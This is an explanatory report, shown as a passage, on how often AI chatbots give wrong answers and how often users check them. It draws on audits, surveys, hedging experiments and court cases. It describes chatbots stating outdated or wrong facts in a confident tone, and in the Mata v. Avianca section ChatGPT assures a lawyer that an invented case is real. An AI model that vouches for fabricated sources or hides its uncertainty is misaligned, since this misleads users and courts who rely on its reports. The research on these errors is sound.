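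The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Many of the errors involved facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, gives several examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly asylum support rate as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

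Gemini also made a mistake that would be very hard for a user to spot. When asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, it subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 arrivals up to and including 1 August, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August.

Some answers changed from day to day. When Full Fact asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won its latest European title in 2025. A user who asked on two different days might therefore have caught the error, as a consistency check does, but someone who asked only once had no warning. Full Fact reports that the models gave right, outdated and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

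The twenty-two questions chosen by fact-checkers and the errors Full Fact collected in its everyday work can show what kinds of error reach users, but they can't give an overall rate. Grok, for example, misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv, and a police video of a rally in London as a protest from 2020. Chatbots made some of the mistakes Full Fact collected before it had published its own article on the claim, when there was less for them to find by searching.

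Errors may also affect some users more than others. Stanford University's HAI institute tested six commercial chatbots on stories from six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi. They relied mostly on English-language sources whatever the language of the question, and cited English Wikipedia more than any other source.

### Did fewer refusals cause more falsehoods?

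NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, repeatedly tests leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. Unlike the other audits, it counts non-responses separately, so its results can show whether errors rise as abstentions fall. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off, because chatbots that gained web search stopped declining to answer but began to repeat what they found on unreliable sites.

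The share of remaining replies, which debunked the claim, also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the additional answers included both falsehoods and corrections. The comparison also changes if it ends a month earlier, with the July figures in NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
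| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

By July 2025, the chatbots' non-response rate had fallen to 5%, yet they repeated falsehoods only two percentage points more often than in August 2024. Most of the increase in repeated falsehoods came in August 2025. The claims tested change with each edition, so a harder set that month could explain much of the jump. The combined share of falsehoods and non-responses had fallen from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. NewsGuard (2025) attributed June's poor result to breaking news, about which false claims had spread before reliable reports appeared.

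Even the full-year change doesn't measure the effect of abstention alone. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers made chatbots more willing to answer and gave them web access in the same period. An experiment to separate the two effects would have to change only one of these.

The rate has since come down somewhat. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026. That edition used ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would add ten percentage points to the rate. NewsGuard tested the same eleven products again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate.

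None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary question gets a false answer, because every prompt concerns a claim already known to be false. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* also describes three kinds of simulated user: an innocent one, one who asks leading questions, and one who wants to produce propaganda. Propaganda written for the third kind may do a lot of harm, but it doesn't deceive that user.

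NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also compares chatbots with what people would otherwise read. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to write 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots that received it rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

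When NPR looked only at outright failures to challenge a false narrative, chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. A user who switches from search links to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods of this kind, though the chatbot still gets some wrong. A chatbot that declined such questions could also sometimes send users to a worse source.

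### How often users check

Most of the evidence on whether users check answers comes from surveys. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* summarises the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, and only about one in ten people use a chatbot for news in a given week, so the share among users is probably much higher. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links.

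Users who open a cited source still have to check that it supports the claim. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2 Thinking often cited real sources that didn't. But people can also check an answer without following its links, for example by asking somebody who knows.

Only about 30% of the Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked with GPT-4 seem to have questioned its output. They were professionals who had to defend a recommendation, so casual users may well check less.

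In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of people who get news from chatbots trust that news, compared with 17% of people who don't use chatbots for news. The survey can't show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them. Either way, the people who see the most chatbot errors are also the least likely to suspect them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a similar concern from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of an error or trust the system's judgement more than their own.

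### What hedges and late corrections do

A model can attach a warning to an uncertain answer instead of withholding it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such warnings in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, where 404 people, most of them helped by a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. They seem to have improved by relying less on wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

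In the worked case, hedging raises d, the share of wrong answers that users detect. If hedges on all 400 wrong first answers raised d from 10% to 30%, users would believe 280 of them instead of 360. If the model also hedged the 600 right answers, users would doubt some of those too. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether the answers were right. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

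Psychologists have long studied corrections that come after the error. In a 1994 experiment, Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke or the explosions. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

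Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It suggests that a retraction should include the right answer if the model has it. "It opened in 1874, not 1847" gives the reader of the Harle example a replacement for the wrong date, while "1847 may be wrong" does not. The effect also suggests that elaborating on an error before retracting it makes the error harder to correct, because the reader has already used the wreck of the Adela to make sense of the date. But the readers in 1994 saw news reports rather than chatbot answers, and a correction one sentence after the error may work better than one several messages later.

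### Invented cases in court

Court filings are one of the few places where someone other than the user routinely checks a model's answers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, most often citations to cases that don't exist. The database had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

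These cases show that wrong answers get through every stage of the chain and cause harm, including fines, wasted work for opponents and judges, and damaged claims for clients. They don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, how many invented citations they removed before filing, or how many the courts missed. The number of entries can also grow because more people use AI or because judges check citations more closely, even if the models are improving.

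In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research in a claim against an airline. The brief cited six decisions that did not exist. Before the court stepped in, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and in June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.
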